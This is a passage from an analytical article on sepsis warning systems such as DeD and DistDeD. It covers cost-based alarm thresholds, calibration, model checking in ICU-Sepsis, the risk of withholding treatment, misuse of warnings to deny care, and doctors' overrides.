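Suppose *p* is the probability that a treatment will end in disaster. Let *M* be the cost of giving no warning when it will, and *F* the cost of a needless warning. A warning is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + M).

The harm from a missing warning depends on how often a warning would have changed the outcome. Suppose a warning would save one in 20 of the patients who would otherwise die, so M is 0.05 deaths. Suppose also that one needless warning in 200 leads a doctor to drop a treatment the patient needed, and the patient dies, so F is 0.005 deaths. The threshold is then 0.005/(0.005 + 0.05), or about 9 per cent. If warnings would save only one in 100 of these patients, M falls to 0.01 and the threshold rises to about 33 per cent.

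Fatemi and colleagues did not base their thresholds on how harmful each kind of error is. If their values were accurate probabilities, the red-flag limit of 25 per cent would imply that a missed danger is three times as harmful as a false alarm, and the yellow limit of 15 per cent that it is almost six times as harmful.

The same reasoning applies to choosing between complete warning systems. Killian and colleagues designed DistDeD so that users could adjust it to their tolerance for risk, and they reported the error rates needed for the calculation. The table assumes 1,000 patients, of whom 135 die, as in their test data. The last column shows how many false alarms must count as much as one missed death for each setting to have the lowest weighted total of errors.

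| Setting | Deaths without a warning | Survivors with a false alarm | False alarms per correct warning | Cheapest if one missed death is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 135 | 0 | none | under 1.7 false alarms |
| DeD, yellow limits | 80 | 95 | 1.7 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 57 | 138 | 1.8 | 1.9 to 6 |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 31 | 294 | 2.8 | 6 to 16 |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 12 | 606 | 4.9 | 16 to 21 |
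| A warning for everyone | 0 | 865 | 6.4 | over 21 |

In the first example, a missed death counts as much as ten false alarms, so α = 0.5 is the best setting. In the second, it counts as much as two, so α = 1 is better. The most sensitive setting is the right choice only for a narrow range of these ratios, because beyond that range a hospital might as well watch every patient closely.

These calculations assume that every false alarm does the same harm, which is unlikely on a busy ward. At DeD's false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent per reading, a 20-bed unit would have about five false alarms a week with a reading every four hours, or about 20 with hourly readings at the same error rate. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues note that clinicians frequently complain about systems that highlight irrelevant patients or ones they already know about. If alarms become so common that staff stop reading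 them, the correct ones will not help patients.

### What tests can show

A system is *calibrated* if about 25 in 100 patients die after treatments with an estimated risk of 25 per cent. The threshold formula needs calibrated estimates, but researchers cannot check Q_D\* directly against the records because it assumes the best possible care after the treatment, and the recorded patients received ordinary care. They can check an estimate that assumes ordinary care, and should do so separately for different groups, since opposite errors can cancel out in the average. Fatemi and colleagues did not examine how their method's performance varied with patients' demographics.

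Missed dangers are also hard to count. Researchers can tell from the records which patients died without a warning, but not which of those deaths a different treatment would have prevented. They can count both in a simulator.

A system can score well at detection even when it adds nothing to what doctors already know. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation of commercial software for early sepsis warning. When researchers used only data from before patients received treatments or medical tests, the software was no more accurate than a coin toss. Its predictions may have relied on the doctors' own suspicions, as reflected in the tests they ordered. DeD could have the same weakness, because its state includes the last treatment.

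Even a perfect detection score does not measure how much a system helps patients. Suppose one system predicts all 135 deaths among 1,000 patients, but nobody could have prevented any of them. Another system predicts only 14 deaths, but the doctor can prevent all of them by changing the dose. The second system can help save 14 patients, despite its far lower detection score.

To measure benefit, researchers have to compare decisions and outcomes with and without the system. Experiments with simulated patients can show whether the system changes doctors' decisions, but finding out whether real patients do better requires a trial. According to *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), a study protocol, few such systems are ever evaluated in practice.

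### Checking every path through a simulation

When the probabilities are known, a *model checker* can calculate the exact chance of any event under a policy by considering every possible course of treatment. Gross used one on ICU-Sepsis and found that every policy saves at least 63.3 per cent of the simulated patients and the best saves 87.5 per cent. Even under the best possible care, 44 per cent of patients at some point enter the quarter of states with the worst organ failure. Designers therefore cannot expect a system that warns of severe organ failure to prevent most of it.

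Gross also found a possible flaw in the trained policy, even though it matched the maximum survival rate. In 93.4 per cent of states, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours influenced its choice more than any other input. Gross suspected that the policy had learned to continue or adjust the last dose without responding much to the patient's condition. The network may instead have used the previous dose to identify the state, because each state in this simulation has one fixed set of measurements. A policy that relied on the previous dose in either way could fail with real patients.

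The guarantees apply to the simulation, not to real patients. The 63.3 per cent minimum depends on ICU-Sepsis treating an unsupported action like the average supported one. If unsupported actions were fatal, even random dosing would save less than 1 per cent of simulated patients, so the minimum would also be below 1 per cent. The maximum is the same under both assumptions. The simulation also reflects how one Boston hospital treated patients between 2001 and 2012.

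### Doing nothing, and having no safe option

Giving no fluid and no vasopressor is often the right choice. The policy that Gross checked chose this in 32 per cent of states, and about 22 per cent of simulated patients survived without receiving either. Withholding both is fatal for other patients, so the system has to estimate the risk of doing so, as it does for any other treatment.

Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent risk of death with a vasopressor, 40 per cent with a large dose of fluid and 60 per cent with neither. A system that scores only active treatments, and warns against any with a risk above 25 per cent, will warn against both. A doctor who follows the warnings will give neither, and the patient's risk of death will be twice what it would have been with the vasopressor.

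Adding a score for doing nothing prevents that error, but then all three options exceed the limit and the system rejects them. Comparing the options would still show that the vasopressor is the least dangerous. This is the main drawback of a fixed threshold, and it is worst for the sickest patients. Caps have a similar problem when no policy can satisfy them all.

A relative threshold always leaves at least one option. If a treatment must offer at least 95 per cent of the best available chance of survival, the cut-off here is 66.5 per cent and only the vasopressor passes. But a relative rule alone doesn't show when the patient is in danger, so a designer can use it to choose treatments and use the fixed limit to decide when to call for help.

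A relative rule still allows avoidance when every option is risky, but it also needs a comparison between treatments, which the 2021 argument tried to avoid. Telling the vasopressor from the fluid takes about 360 patients per group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for two doses, while telling the vasopressor from no treatment takes about 42. The records may therefore be enough to rule out doing nothing, even if they cannot rank the other two.

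The score for doing nothing is especially prone to error. Tang and colleagues found that their method often rated doing nothing as nearly equivalent to giving the highest doses of both fluid and vasopressor. They suggested that some patients are so ill that their outcomes are similar with maximum treatment or none. But doctors also withhold treatment from patients who are recovering and from those who have moved to comfort care, and a state that mixes these groups gives a misleading estimate for any one patient.

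### Warnings and the decision to treat

A warning that a patient may be in a dead end could tempt a hospital to give that patient's bed to someone else. Fatemi and colleagues wrote that nobody should use their method in isolation to exclude patients from treatment, for example by refusing to admit them. They added that even a red flag is not a "binary treat/don't treat decision".

In the 2023 comparison, 37 per cent of the patients whom DeD flagged died. A hospital that refused to treat flagged patients would have turned away 63 survivors for every 100 patients flagged.

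Limiting care for flagged patients could also make the warnings look more accurate than they are. If doctors stopped treating half of the flagged patients and all of those died, the death rate in the flagged group would rise from 37 to about 68 per cent. A system retrained on the new records would then estimate a much higher risk for the next patient in the same state. Designers can reduce this danger by wording the warning as a request for urgent review, and by recording every decision to limit care so that researchers can later separate the deaths that followed such decisions from the rest.

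### When survival is not the only goal

A limit on the risk of death can exclude the treatment that a patient would benefit from most. Suppose treatment A kills 6 per cent of patients and the rest recover fully. Treatment B kills only 2 per cent, but 40 per cent of the survivors need dialysis for life. A patient values life on dialysis at 0.6, where full health is 1 and death is 0. The expected benefits are

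A: 0.94 × 1 = 0.94

B: 0.98 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.82.

A system with a 5 per cent limit on deaths would exclude A, and the patient would lose 0.12, the equivalent of more than a tenth of a healthy life. B is better only for patients who value life on dialysis at about 0.9 or more. Ranking the treatments by survival alone would lead to the same mistake, because that score also leaves out what happens to the patient's kidneys.

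Defenders of a threshold can reply that the advantage of A depends on a second estimate, which may also be wrong. If only 10 per cent of B's survivors need dialysis, A and B both have a benefit of 0.94, and following the limit loses no benefit. Deaths are usually easier to count than later disabilities, so a designer may reasonably prefer a rule based on the more reliable number.

A relative threshold would solve this case. A's 94 per cent chance of survival is above the cutoff of 93.1 per cent (95 per cent of B's 98 per cent), so both treatments stay available and the patient can choose between them. Tang and colleagues proposed set-valued policies partly because survival is easy to measure but does not cover everything patients care about. If A killed 10 per cent of patients, however, the relative rule would exclude it too, although its expected benefit of 0.90 would still be higher than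 B's.

The designer can also write exceptions in advance, such as for patients who accept a higher risk of death to avoid permanent disability. Doctors still need a way to override the limit in conflicts that nobody foresaw. Overrides bring back the errors that the limit was meant to prevent, so the system should record each one and prompt the doctor for a reason. If doctors regularly override the same warning and their patients do well, the threshold is probably wrong, although the doctors may also be choosing the patients most likely to do well. In the experiment with 228 physicians, those who saw a simple recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it, which is a good reason to let doctors overrule a system in complex cases.
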